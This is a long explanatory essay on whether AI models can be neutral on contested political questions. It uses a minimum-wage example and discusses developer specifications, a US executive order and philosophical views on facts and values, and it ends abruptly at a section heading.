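# Can an AI model be neutral on contested questions when the facts it reports depend on value judgments?

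## What neutrality means and what developers have promised

Political neutrality in AI concerns how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, should answer when people disagree about politics or morals. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both promised in published documents that their models will get the facts right and treat competing sides fairly. Since July 2025, the US government has asked for something similar in the models it buys. Philosophers have argued for decades, mostly with scientists in mind, that stating facts and making value judgments are harder to separate than such promises imply. How serious a problem this is for the developers depends on what "neutral" means and on what they promised.

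### A sentence about the minimum wage

Suppose a user asks what happened after a state raised its minimum wage, and a model answers, "Raising the minimum wage cost few jobs." The model has made four choices in writing that sentence, as a person would, even though the sentence reads as plain fact and many economists would agree with it.

A writer who says that a minimum-wage increase "cost few jobs" has chosen to assert it rather than write "probably cost few jobs" or "economists disagree about how many jobs it cost". In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), Cengiz, Dube and colleagues studied 138 state-level increases in the United States and found that the number of jobs lost below each new minimum roughly equalled the number of extra jobs at or just above it. In *The Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage* (2019), the Congressional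 Budget Office gave a median estimate of 1.3 million jobs lost from a federal minimum of $15 an hour, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million. The two studies concern different increases, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone writing about a new case has to draw on both.

The evidence alone doesn't determine which of these versions to write. The writer also needs an assertion threshold, a view on how probable a claim must be before they state it as fact. False reassurance may put cashiers out of work, while excessive caution may deny them a raise that would have helped them. Philosophers call this inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

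Word choice can also involve judgment. "Few" doesn't specify a number. The budget office's 1.3 million jobs are less than one percent of American employment, so one writer can fairly call that few and another can fairly write "more than a million jobs". Saying the jobs were a "cost" suggests that something was gained in return, while "destroyed" does not. Many ordinary words describe a thing and evaluate it at once. Philosophers call the ideas behind such words thick concepts, with "cruel" and "courageous" as stock examples, but it is not obvious which of the words here belong among them.

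The sentence also depends on what counts as a lost job. A dismissal presumably counts, but it is less clear whether to count a cut in hours or a job that an employer would have created but didn't. An employer who cuts every worker from forty hours a week to thirty eliminates a quarter of the work without eliminating any jobs. Jardim, Long and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Wage Increases, Wages, and Low-Wage Employment*, studied Seattle's move to a $13 minimum wage and estimated that hours worked in low-wage jobs fell by around 9 percent while hourly pay in those jobs rose by around 3 percent. Someone who counts jobs and someone who counts hours can report different facts about the same city without either of them miscalculating.

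Finally, the writer has to choose which facts to put beside the sentence. In its 2019 report the budget office also projected that the $15 minimum would raise the pay of 17 million workers, lift 1.3 million people out of poverty, raise prices for consumers and reduce business owners' earnings. If the writer follows "cost few jobs" with the raises for 17 million workers, most readers will think the policy worthwhile, but they will be warier if the Seattle figures on hours come next. Every sentence in both versions could be accurate. Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that accuracy is not enough for neutrality, because a writer can deceive people in many ways using only true facts.

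The writer's value judgments are the place to look for bias in the sentence, but they don't prove that the writer took a side, because a judgment that both sides share favours neither of them.

### Contested questions and the facts beneath them

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree, at least partly because their values differ. "Should the state raise the minimum wage?" is contested, because two economists who accept the same job-loss estimate can still disagree about whether raises for 17 million workers justify the loss of 1.3 million jobs. "How many people worked in Ohio's restaurants last year?" is not contested, even if most people would get it wrong. Whether vaccines cause autism is not contested in this sense either, because the many people who disagree about it are mostly not informed. The definition depends on who counts as informed, so people who reject the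 experts on a topic will also reject how the definition classifies it.

A model that answers a contested question usually states some facts before it describes the disagreement. The factual substrate of an answer is everything it presents as plain fact: its claims, wording, categories and selection of material. The substrate matters most here because a model can decline to say whether the minimum wage should rise, describe both camps' arguments courteously, and still rely on a substrate that favours one of them. For example, "Raising the minimum wage eliminated few jobs, but people disagree about whether it was right" favours one side if the first half is less certain than it sounds.

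Some values are uncontroversial in factual reporting, such as accuracy and consistency with the evidence. Philosophers call these epistemic values because they bear on truth. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or practical, such as fairness, liberty, the welfare of low-paid workers or the survival of small firms. The worry about neutrality is that epistemic values alone may not be enough for a writer to settle which factual claims to make.

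### Neutral in aim, in procedure or in effect

People who ask for neutrality can want at least three things. Neutrality of aim means not intending to favour any side. Neutrality of procedure means applying the same rules to every side. Neutrality of effect means leaving no side better or worse off.

A developer can be neutral in aim, procedure or effect without being neutral in all three. Suppose a developer has no view on the minimum wage and gives its model a single rule: state an economic finding without qualification when most published studies support it, regardless of which side it helps. That developer is neutral in aim and, as far as the rule goes, in procedure. But if most studies happen to find only small job losses, the model's answers will help supporters of a higher minimum wage. Conversely, a developer could keep adjusting the model's answers so that public support for the policy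 didn't change. This would achieve neutrality of effect on that question by treating the two sides' evidence differently.

Political philosophers first worked out these distinctions for states. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a liberal state should treat citizens who hold different "comprehensive doctrines", his term for whole outlooks on life, religious or secular. He kept a version of neutrality of aim, under which the state's institutions should not set out to favour one such doctrine over another. He gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any constitution, however just, influences which ways of life attract followers over the generations. His example was a religious sect that wants to keep its children apart from the modern world. A liberal state will insist that those children learn about their civic rights, including the fact that leaving the faith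 is no crime, and some of them will then leave, even though the lesson was not designed to shrink the sect. Rawls thought it futile for a state to try to counteract such influences, or even to work out how deep they go.

He also conceded that his principles of justice were substantive moral principles, which went further than procedural values such as consistency and impartiality. He defended them as common ground that people with different outlooks could share. So in the best-known liberal defence of something like neutrality, he claimed only that the parties could all accept the values it rests on, which is more defensible than claiming that it is free of values.

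The case against neutrality of effect is, if anything, stronger for a model than for a state. Stray observes that developers can't make a machine neutral by training it to have no effect on what people believe, because such a machine would lie to keep them from changing their minds. Suppose a user believes that the last increase wiped out a fifth of the state's restaurant jobs and asks for the figures. If the figures don't show this, an honest answer will shift the user's views, probably toward supporting the policy. The model could leave the belief unchanged only by withholding or falsifying the figures. This conflict with accuracy arises within a single conversation, whereas Rawls had to argue from the general sociology of free societies. Stray also considers "objectivity" too incoherent a concept to be useful, and would instead judge an answer by whether people on each side think it fairly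 includes their perspective.

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher at Oxford, offered a different kind of help in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, neutrality is a relation to the parties in a conflict. People are neutral when they could affect the fortunes of both sides, help or hinder the two equally, and do so because the effect is equal. Help and hindrance come in amounts, so neutrality comes in degrees. Raz discussed a country that sells food to one of two states at war and has no dealings with the other. If it keeps selling, it sustains its customer's war effort. If it stops, it damages its customer and so helps the enemy. Whether the sales are neutral seems to depend on whether one measures from the ordinary course of trade or from no involvement at all. Some writers had concluded from such cases that neutrality is an illusion. Raz thought that too quick: a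 country may be unable to be perfectly neutral and still have a choice between being more neutral and less. (He was no partisan of neutral government, incidentally. He thought that states may promote good ways of life.)

The idea that neutrality comes in degrees applies fairly well to models. An answer that says "few jobs" and adds the range of estimates is closer to neutral than one that says "few jobs" and calls the critics shills. But comparing answers this way requires some idea of what neutrality means, and a change that makes an answer more neutral in one sense may make it less neutral in another. A developer that promises to be "as neutral as possible" hasn't promised very much until it specifies which sense it means.

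### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers now make these promises in model specifications, which Kembery, Lambert and colleagues define in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) as documents that describe how developers intend their models to behave. They note that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish them. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it often. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025), for example, added principles for users under 18. The latest edition is dated 29 October 2026, but the wording below comes from the October 2025 edition.

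In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company tells the model to take an objective point of view by default, and to begin by sorting questions:

- On factual questions ("Is the Earth flat?"), the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support".
- On personal preferences (the example is anchovy ice cream), it should chat casually and respect people's tastes.
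- On moral or ethical questions ("Should euthanasia be legal?"), it should generally present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance".

This scheme treats whether the state should raise the minimum wage as a moral question and whether the last increase led to job losses as a factual one. On the factual question the model should follow the science, so it could report that the increase "cost few jobs" as a plain fact. Most political questions mix the two kinds, so the model gets different instructions for two parts of the same answer.

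Two further instructions apply to controversial topics in general. The model should "avoid subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". Where a topic has several sides, it should make the strongest case for each and allocate attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support can conflict, since many people may hold a view that has little evidence behind it, and almost nobody outside a few universities may hold one that is well supported. OpenAI does not explain how the model should weigh the two.

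OpenAI also makes an exception for "fundamental human rights violations", such as genocide and slavery, where the model should "clearly state these are wrong". A developer could defend this as consistent with neutrality, because informed people do not divide over slavery, so it is hardly a contested question by the definition above. The defence is weaker when people disagree about whether a practice is a violation. Opponents of abortion and opponents of the death penalty often regard the practice they oppose as one, and by leaving it off the list OpenAI implies that, at least for this purpose, it does not. Under a related instruction, the model should answer plainly where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", which requires somebody to decide which perspectives are valid.

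OpenAI mostly treats neutrality as a matter of aim and procedure. It says the model must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and it counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. But it also holds that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is an agenda in itself, since a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". That argument is about effect, because a refusal to discuss an uprising may have no political aim and may apply equally to everyone who asks.

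The sample answers in the document show how hard the instructions are to follow. On whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, OpenAI approves an answer that states as fact that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue for public services", but introduces the claim that they discourage investment with "opponents suggest". The difference is small, and the same answer attributes the fairness argument to proponents, so it would be unfair to make much of it. Still, a critic of the tax could reasonably ask why the model states one economic effect as fact and attributes the other to one side. In another approved answer, the model describes the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 as "protests and massacre". "Massacre" condemns as well as describes, but it is accurate, and a blander word would leave readers less informed.

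OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that a model may adjust its tone to unspoken cues, but only an explicit instruction from a user or from a developer building on the model can override the default of objectivity. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec gives the example of a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages (standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see) to intentionally compromise objectivity. Because the pledge covers only intentional changes, it gives no assurance about slants that OpenAI introduced without meaning to.

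In the March post, OpenAI also says that what it means for a model to be "helpful and safe" is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making", and argues that a more intelligent model would not remove the need for such decisions. The company therefore accepts that values go into the design of its models' behaviour, but it doesn't extend the point to the facts that the models report.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec seems to have left the promise of objectivity in place, despite extensive reorganisation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new edition is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed guidance on style but kept approaching questions objectively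 as one of its stronger defaults. Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one by guessing what they would like to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged them philosophically and practically similar. The document describes a target, since OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

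OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a draft of its economic proposals for the United States, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*. A spokesperson said that the company was streamlining the text and pointed to the Model Spec's commitment to objectivity. That explanation may be true, and one deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its position.

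### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Model Spec, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), covers the company's general-access Claude models and spends more of its length on the character Anthropic hopes the model will have than on rules. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision of the Model Spec may have widened the difference.

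Anthropic wants people of every political persuasion to "rightly" regard Claude as fair and trustworthy. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes this goal to explain why the company mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values, outside a short list of absolute prohibitions. The word "rightly" means that Claude has to deserve this reputation, so Anthropic can't meet the standard just by pleasing everyone. It needs some idea of fairness that doesn't reduce to what people across the spectrum happen to think of the model.

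Under the more specific instructions, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do, and prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones "where possible". Anthropic had already put much of this into Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The guidelines from November 2025 included using neutral terminology, refraining from persuasive rhetoric, and being able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing an opposing view well enough that its supporters would accept the description (Fortune, 2025).

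The phrase "where possible" allows for subjects that may have no neutral word, but it doesn't specify what Claude should do then. Claude could pick the less loaded of two loaded words, use both, or attribute each to the people who favour it, and these options produce quite different answers.

Anthropic also goes further than OpenAI by saying that its whole approach to ethics is not fully neutral. A company that tries to give a model good values needs some idea of which values are good. Where full neutrality isn't possible, Anthropic aims for judgments that a wide range of people could be comfortable with, much as Rawls defended his principles as common ground. This admission concerns Claude's ethics, though, and on political topics Anthropic still treats factual accuracy and neutral wording as things Claude can largely deliver.

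OpenAI's instructions make it easier to hold a developer to its word, because people can check, or at least argue about, whether an answer contains subjective terms. Checking whether Claude deserves its reputation for fairness is much harder.

### The US government as a customer

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be neutral. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public, but the government is a very large customer, and Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes AI companies as under pressure to prove that their models are politically neutral.

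The order contains two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer truthfully when users want facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

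Like OpenAI's pledge on system messages, the order covers only what is done "intentionally", so a vendor that never meant to bias its model appears to comply even if the model leans to one side. The order also makes an exception for judgments that users can find out about, which turns part of the neutrality requirement into a disclosure requirement. Its own wording raises the problem of word choice too. Supporters of diversity programmes would not call their own position "woke" or "dogma", and the order names no dogma from the other side.

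In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued a memorandum on how to apply the order. It directs agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. It also directs them to get from vendors, at a minimum, an acceptable-use policy, summaries of the model or its data (known as model cards, system cards and data cards), guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that breach the principles. An agency that needs more can ask how the vendor trained and adjusted the model, what instructions the system prompt contains, how the model performed on tests for bias, and whether a third party has modified it.

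The memorandum sets no minimum score for models. Vendors show compliance largely by documenting what they did. This fits an order about intentions, because system prompts and training choices are reasonable evidence of what a developer was trying to do. They are weaker evidence of whether a model was right to write "cost few jobs".

### Four shared assumptions

OpenAI, Anthropic and the federal government differ a good deal in tone and in why they want neutrality, but their instructions depend on the same four assumptions, which none of them argues for. The drafters often write "generally", "by default" and "where possible", so they probably don't mean that the assumptions always hold. But each assumption has to be at least roughly true for the instructions to work.

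- Facts can be asserted without a value judgment. OpenAI sends factual questions to the evidence and moral ones to a survey of perspectives, and the executive order lists truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as separate principles. If the decision to write "cost few jobs" without a "probably" depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, a moral or practical judgment has already entered on the factual side.
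- Neutral words exist. OpenAI tells its model to avoid subjective terms, which presupposes that other terms remain. Anthropic's "where possible" weakens the assumption to the claim that neutral words exist often enough to be worth looking for.
- Categories are given. The instructions on objectivity and balance cover what a model should claim and how it should phrase the claim. They do not address who decides what counts as a lost job, and a model that takes its figures from a published study also takes over the definition that the study's economists chose.
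- Emphasis can follow a rule. OpenAI's rule is proportion to acceptance and evidential support, and Anthropic asks for balance. Applied to the minimum wage, the rule would have to settle whether the 17 million raises, the Seattle hours or the higher prices belong in the sentence after "cost few jobs", and in what order.

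## Four answers to whether neutrality is possible

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether neutrality is possible. Some think a writer can separate facts from values and leave the verdict to the reader. Others think neutrality is impossible. A third view is that writers can approximate neutrality but not reach it, and a fourth is that they should stop claiming to be neutral and state their values instead. People can hold more than one of these views. For example, the AI researchers who argue most directly that neutrality is impossible also recommend approximating it.

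### Separation

Between 1913 and 1917, German social scientists argued over whether professors should recommend policies to their students with the authority of science. Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, thought they should not. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), he asked scholars to keep establishing facts separate from judging whether those facts are satisfactory. He admitted that he often struggled to do this himself, but he thought people could still have a duty that they never fulfil perfectly.

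Weber's reason was that evidence can't prove an ultimate value. He gave the example of a syndicalist, a member of a radical union movement. A scholar might show the syndicalist that a general strike would fail and provoke a reaction that left workers weaker. A syndicalist who strikes to win should then reconsider, but these findings don't count against the conviction of one who strikes to stay true to it. Weber thought the scholar's job was to state the syndicalist's position in its most consistent form and report what it would require and lead to.

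Weber did not think sounding neutral was enough. He preferred openly passionate lecturers to calm ones who mixed facts with evaluations, because listeners could allow for the passion. He thought a compromise between two political positions was no easier to prove than either extreme, and that the worst abuse was to promote a preference by "letting the facts speak for themselves". A model that writes "cost few jobs", then mentions the raises for 17 million workers, and then declines to give an opinion may influence readers as much as one that gives an opinion.

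In *Hypothetical value judgements*, Gerhard Schurz (2024) offers a modern version of Weber's view. He argues that moral and political values may influence which questions researchers ask and what people do with the answers, but should not influence how researchers gather evidence and test claims. A drug company may pay for a study of antidepressants because it sells them, but once the researchers have a precise question, Schurz argues, the best method for answering it does not depend on what the company wants.

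Experts can still give advice on this view, as long as they make it conditional. If people can't achieve an end E without a means M, which Schurz writes as □(E → M), he derives O(E) → O(M), where O stands for "is valuable". This means that if E is valuable, all things considered, then so is M. The expert supplies the conditional and the reader decides whether E is valuable. The expert also has to list the side effects of M, since people often endorse an end before they know what achieving it would involve. And M has to be necessary or the best option available. For example, wanting fresh air doesn't justify knocking a hole in the wall, even though the hole would let air in.

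Schurz illustrates the difference with two statements by the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. In December 2020 it called a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view". Schurz objects that no facts about a virus can establish this, because the conclusion depends on how one weighs health against freedom. A year later the academy set out two options, a strict lockdown for everyone or contact restrictions for the unvaccinated. Citizens could then reject the option the academy preferred without denying the science.

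He deals with inductive risk in the same way. Suppose seismologists put the probability of a serious earthquake at p. Evacuating does residents an amount of harm C whether or not the earthquake comes, and staying at home does them harm H if it does. The expected harm of staying is p × H, so evacuating is better when p × H is greater than C. If p is 5 percent, people should leave if they think being caught at home would be more than 20 times as bad as evacuating. The seismologists can announce that rule without deciding for anyone how bad either outcome is. A mother may leave while a farmer with animals to look after stays, without either misreading the science.

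A model could treat the minimum wage similarly. By the budget office's estimate, about 13 workers would get a raise for every job lost. The model could write that, counting only raises and job losses, the policy does more good than harm if losing a job is less than 13 times as bad as getting a raise is good. That sentence is clumsy, but a supporter and an opponent could both accept it. Still, it doesn't justify considering only those two effects, and it relies on an estimate that somebody had to judge good enough to use.

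### Impossibility

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that every available way of avoiding a position turns out to be a position:

- A developer can't make a model neutral by keeping it in the centre, because moderate views are political positions too.
- Silence doesn't work either, since inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. A country that stays out of a war between unequal neighbours helps the larger one.
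- The commitment to neutrality itself expresses values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares.
- Even if a developer succeeded, nobody could confirm it. The consequences of an answer are uncertain, and outsiders can't fully know what a developer intended.

They also give technical reasons. People write the text that models learn from and rate the answers that developers use to refine the models, so human biases enter at both stages, often by accident and sometimes on purpose. Models also produce their answers partly at random, so a model could favour neither side on average and still favour one in a given answer. In *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief, members of the same team add that developers make countless decisions about data and behaviour, any of which can introduce bias.

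These arguments vary in strength. The point about the centre, which Weber made a century earlier, seems right, but it counts only against the view that neutrality means moderation. Weber himself concluded that scholars should describe the competing positions without adopting one. The point about silence, like OpenAI's objection to refusals, concerns only neutrality of effect.

Neutrality is hard to verify, which is a good reason to doubt a developer who claims to have achieved it, but this doesn't prove that no developer has. Procedure is easier to check than intentions or effects, because anyone can ask a model matching questions from each side and compare the answers. When answers vary randomly, one that favors a side doesn't show that the model is biased, just as landing heads once doesn't show that a coin is, though this may not reassure a user who sees only one answer.

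Fisher and colleagues concede part of this, so their title is somewhat stronger than their argument. They allow that a narrower neutrality may be possible, in which political principles are justified without assuming that one idea of the good life is superior, provided people accept that this neutrality rests on values such as tolerance.

Even if neutrality were proven impossible, that would not settle what developers should aim for. In *For Values in Science*, Matthew Brown rejects the ideal of value-free science but grants that an ideal can be worth pursuing even if nobody can achieve it. Jeroen Van Bouwel also separates whether the ideal is achievable from whether it is worth pursuing, and argues that one recent version of it would do harm.

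### Approximation

Fisher and colleagues recommend approximating neutrality, and they cite Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight techniques, of which four apply to a single output, three to a whole system, and one to the "ecosystem" of all the models that people use. In the table, M(x) is a model's reply to a question x.

| Technique | Definition | Main benefit | Main cost |
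|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (output) | M(x) = ∅; the model gives no answer | Clear, and avoids biased content | Frustrates users, and may keep people from learning their rights |
| Avoidance (output) | dist(M(x), y*) > k; the reply differs in meaning from a direct answer y* by more than k | Gives the user some information | Can confuse, or hint at an answer |
| Reasonable pluralism (output) | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ}; the reply contains all m reasonable viewpoints | Gives the fullest picture | Long, and somebody must decide what is reasonable |
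| Output transparency (output) | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)}; an answer with bias i comes with a description of that bias | Lets readers allow for the bias | The biased content can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality (system) | M(x; K) ≈ M(x; L); replies stay alike when details about the user or topic change from K to L | Treats people consistently | Rules out tailored answers |
| Reflective neutrality (system) | A user with bias j gets a model with bias j | Gives users what they want | May entrench what they already believe |
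| System transparency (system) | A model with bias i comes with a general description B(i) | Helps people choose a model | Leaves the bias in place |
| Neutrality through diversity (ecosystem) | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k; the available models differ by more than k | Offers a choice of viewpoints | Contradictory answers, and possibly unsafe models |

Some of these drawbacks are easy to miss. Suppose a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model avoids the question by replying that the current share is 30 percent. Fisher and colleagues point out that the user may take this accurate reply as an endorsement of the figure.

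They rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control over what they see. None does well on all five, though uniform neutrality comes closest, lacking only user control. In their ratings, no technique provides both safety and user control. Refusal, avoidance and uniform neutrality provide safety, while the other five provide control. A developer who accepts these ratings and wants both will have to combine techniques.

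Some of the techniques also have incompatible goals, so they don't all lie on a single scale that ends in perfect neutrality. Under uniform neutrality, a restaurant owner and a union organiser get the same account of the minimum wage, while under reflective neutrality each gets an account that suits them. Similarly, a flat map can preserve areas or angles but not both, yet some maps are plainly worse than others. We can call one answer less slanted than another without being able to describe an answer with no slant. But a developer still has to decide which distortions matter most.

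Philosophers of science disagree about whether value-freedom is one ideal or several. In *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, Kevin Elliott classifies ways to conceive of it and thinks some formulations might survive the standard objections. Brown regards these as variations on a single ideal and insists that it is all or nothing, because either moral and political values may serve as reasons for accepting a scientific claim or they may not. Although people can't partly adopt such a rule, they can break it more or less often, and researchers who want to approximate neutrality mostly care about how often and how badly it is broken.

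Developers also have to decide when to use each technique. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree whose questions include whether the user wants information or an opinion, whether people debate several perspectives, and whether a balanced overview is feasible. They acknowledge that it works poorly for "Is climate change caused by human activity?", where the outcome depends on whether one classes the fact as contested.

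Their tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, now long superseded, had the same difficulty. The researchers thought that questions about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration deserved plain answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints in 69 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 35 percent. These figures are rough because GPT-4o labelled the answers, and human raters agreed with its labels only about half the time on this task. Whatever the exact figures, calling those answers too neutral requires first deciding that the rights are not up for debate.

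### Disclosure

Brown reports a near consensus among philosophers who specialise in science and values that science can't and shouldn't be value-free. Many of them conclude that scientists should be open about the values they use. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) write in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, "Choices must be made, and values will be involved." They think it best to recognise this explicitly, since unexamined values will shape the results anyway. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, expects that giving up the ideal would allow more open discussion of what goes into scientific judgments. *The importance of values for science* (2023) asks scientists to be as open about their values as they already are about their evidence.

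Weber also wanted some disclosure, saying that lecturers who insisted on giving their opinions should at least make clear which statements were opinions. But he thought the other statements could be purely factual, whereas defenders of disclosure think those depend on values too. On their view, a model that writes "cost few jobs" might add that "few" means a loss of less than one percent, that it counts jobs rather than hours, and that it treats false reassurance as about as harmful as a false alarm.

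Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" for whole AI systems, modelled on food labels. It would show a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic policy, social policy and attitudes to the establishment. It would also list likely sources of bias, including the training data and the make-up of the teams that built and tested the model. Different countries and languages would need separate labels. Fisher and colleagues worry about who would write them. A government could require a label that reports how strongly a model supports the current leader. Civil society groups would be more independent but couldn't force companies to cooperate.

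Disclosure is probably harder for a developer than for a scientist. Scientists can usually say why they chose a threshold or a definition, though they sometimes deceive themselves about their reasons. A developer may not know which values its model absorbed from billions of pages of other people's writing, and can disclose only the ones it has found. Writing the disclosure also requires value judgments, on a smaller scale, about what to include and how to word it.

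Schurz objects for a different reason. He worries that readers will trust experts who share their values and distrust the rest, and thinks conditional advice avoids this because experts don't have to reveal which side they are on. Some philosophers would rather let the public keep believing that science is value-free, to protect trust in it. Schurz calls that proposal cynical.

### From value judgments to taking sides

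People who think that value-laden facts make neutrality impossible usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. An answer to a contested question has a factual substrate.
2. Settling that substrate requires non-epistemic value judgments.
3. A choice that requires a non-epistemic value judgment takes a side.
4. An answer that takes a side is not neutral.
5. Therefore no answer to a contested question is neutral.

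Philosophers have mostly debated premise 2, but the conclusion also depends on premise 3, the linking premise, which is false as stated. A value judgment favours one side only if the sides disagree about that value. Suppose a writer leaves illegal child labour out of a count of lost jobs because they don't consider its disappearance a loss. That is a moral judgment, but supporters and opponents of the minimum wage would both make it, so it doesn't favour either side.

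The sides may share a value and still weigh it differently. Nearly everyone in the minimum-wage debate cares about both jobs and pay, for instance, and much of the disagreement is about how many lost jobs a given raise is worth. A writer can rely on common ground for the judgment that job losses are bad, but not for a judgment of how bad they are compared with low pay.

A disputed value also matters only when it changes the answer. Suppose that supporters of the policy would state "the increase eliminated few jobs" as fact once it was 80 percent probable, while opponents would insist on 95. If the evidence makes the claim 99 percent probable, the writer can assert it by either standard, and at 60 percent the writer should hedge by either standard. The writer has to choose between the sides only when the probability falls between 80 and 95 percent. How often that happens is an empirical question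 and will vary by topic.

There are still objections to relying on shared values. Weber thought that scholars should question widely accepted values, because wide acceptance doesn't make a value true. He was right, but a writer who wants to be neutral between two parties only needs them to agree on a value, whether or not it is true. The more serious problem is deciding whose agreement counts, since a smaller party may reject a value that both major parties accept. Hicks and colleagues argue that scientists can use collective or shared values in place of their own. Schurz replies that a polarised society may have no shared value to use, and also mentions the worry that groups with little influence, whose values differ from the majority's, will lose out.

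Agreement about values also doesn't ensure that an answer is equally useful to everyone. The philosopher of science Hugh Lacey distinguishes two ideals, impartiality and neutrality. In *Is Science Value Free?*, he defines impartiality as accepting a theory if and only if it satisfies cognitive values, such as fit with the data and explanatory power, to a high degree by the most rigorous standards available. Under this ideal, moral and political values don't decide which theories scientists accept. Neutrality concerns what people can do with the results. In an interview that Meckien (2014) published as *Hugh Lacey's Model to Analyze the Relationship between Values and Scientific Endeavor*, Lacey describes it as the ideal that scientific knowledge as a whole should serve all value outlooks more or less equally. This is close to neutrality of effect, except that Lacey wants every side to benefit.

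Lacey's main example is genetically modified crops. He accepts that the molecular biology behind them is impartial, but thinks it serves agribusiness far better than it serves agroecology, an approach to farming that emphasises sustainability and the well-being of local communities. In *Values and the Conduct of Science* (1999), he traces the imbalance to the questions researchers ask. Those who ask how to maximise production of a crop will tend to develop biotechnology, while those who ask how to grow it so that everyone in the region eats well and the environment survives will need to study agroecology. Lacey would support research on both questions, and would not reject a sound finding because of who benefits from it.

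A model that reports research impartially can therefore fail to be neutral in Lacey's sense. If economists had published fifty studies of job losses for every study of how higher prices affect retired people, an accurate summary would be most useful to readers who care about jobs. The model shouldn't suppress some of the fifty studies to balance its summary. It could tell readers what economists have not studied, although that would only partly make up for the missing research.

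### Where the four views part

The remaining disagreements are about the choices in the minimum-wage sentence. On assertion, Schurz thinks a writer can report the probability of error and let readers apply their own thresholds. Brown and Hicks and colleagues answer that the probability is also an estimate that may be wrong, so someone still has to judge when it is good enough to report. If they are right, adding "probably" to "cost few jobs" doesn't avoid a value judgment.

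Schurz also thinks that writers can always separate a word like "massacre" into a description and an evaluation if they take the trouble. Fisher and colleagues stress that what seems neutral from one cultural or ideological perspective may seem biased from another. Both could be right, since a careful paraphrase of "massacre" may offend people who think the plain word is the accurate one.

The dispute over categories is about borderline cases. When pathologists can't tell whether a growth in a laboratory rat is cancerous, Schurz would have them mark the case and leave it out of the statistics. This works less well for the minimum wage, because leaving out workers whose hours fell lowers the measured harm, as supporters of the policy would prefer. Someone who favours disclosure would accept either way of counting if the writer stated the rule.

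Separation helps least with emphasis. Weber and Schurz both let values guide the choice of what to investigate, and a user's question partly narrows that choice for a model. But a model could say dozens of true things in response to "What happened after the state raised its minimum wage?", with no obvious order for them. Reasonable pluralism would require the model to include every reasonable viewpoint, and Fisher and colleagues accept that no answer has room for all of them.

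## Whether stating a fact requires a value judgment

Philosophers have argued longer about whether to assert the claim at all than about the other three choices in the minimum-wage sentence. Douglas recounts that philosophers in the 1930s and 1940s separated how researchers come up with ideas from how they justify them, and held that justification should rest only on reason and evidence.

### Rudner's argument

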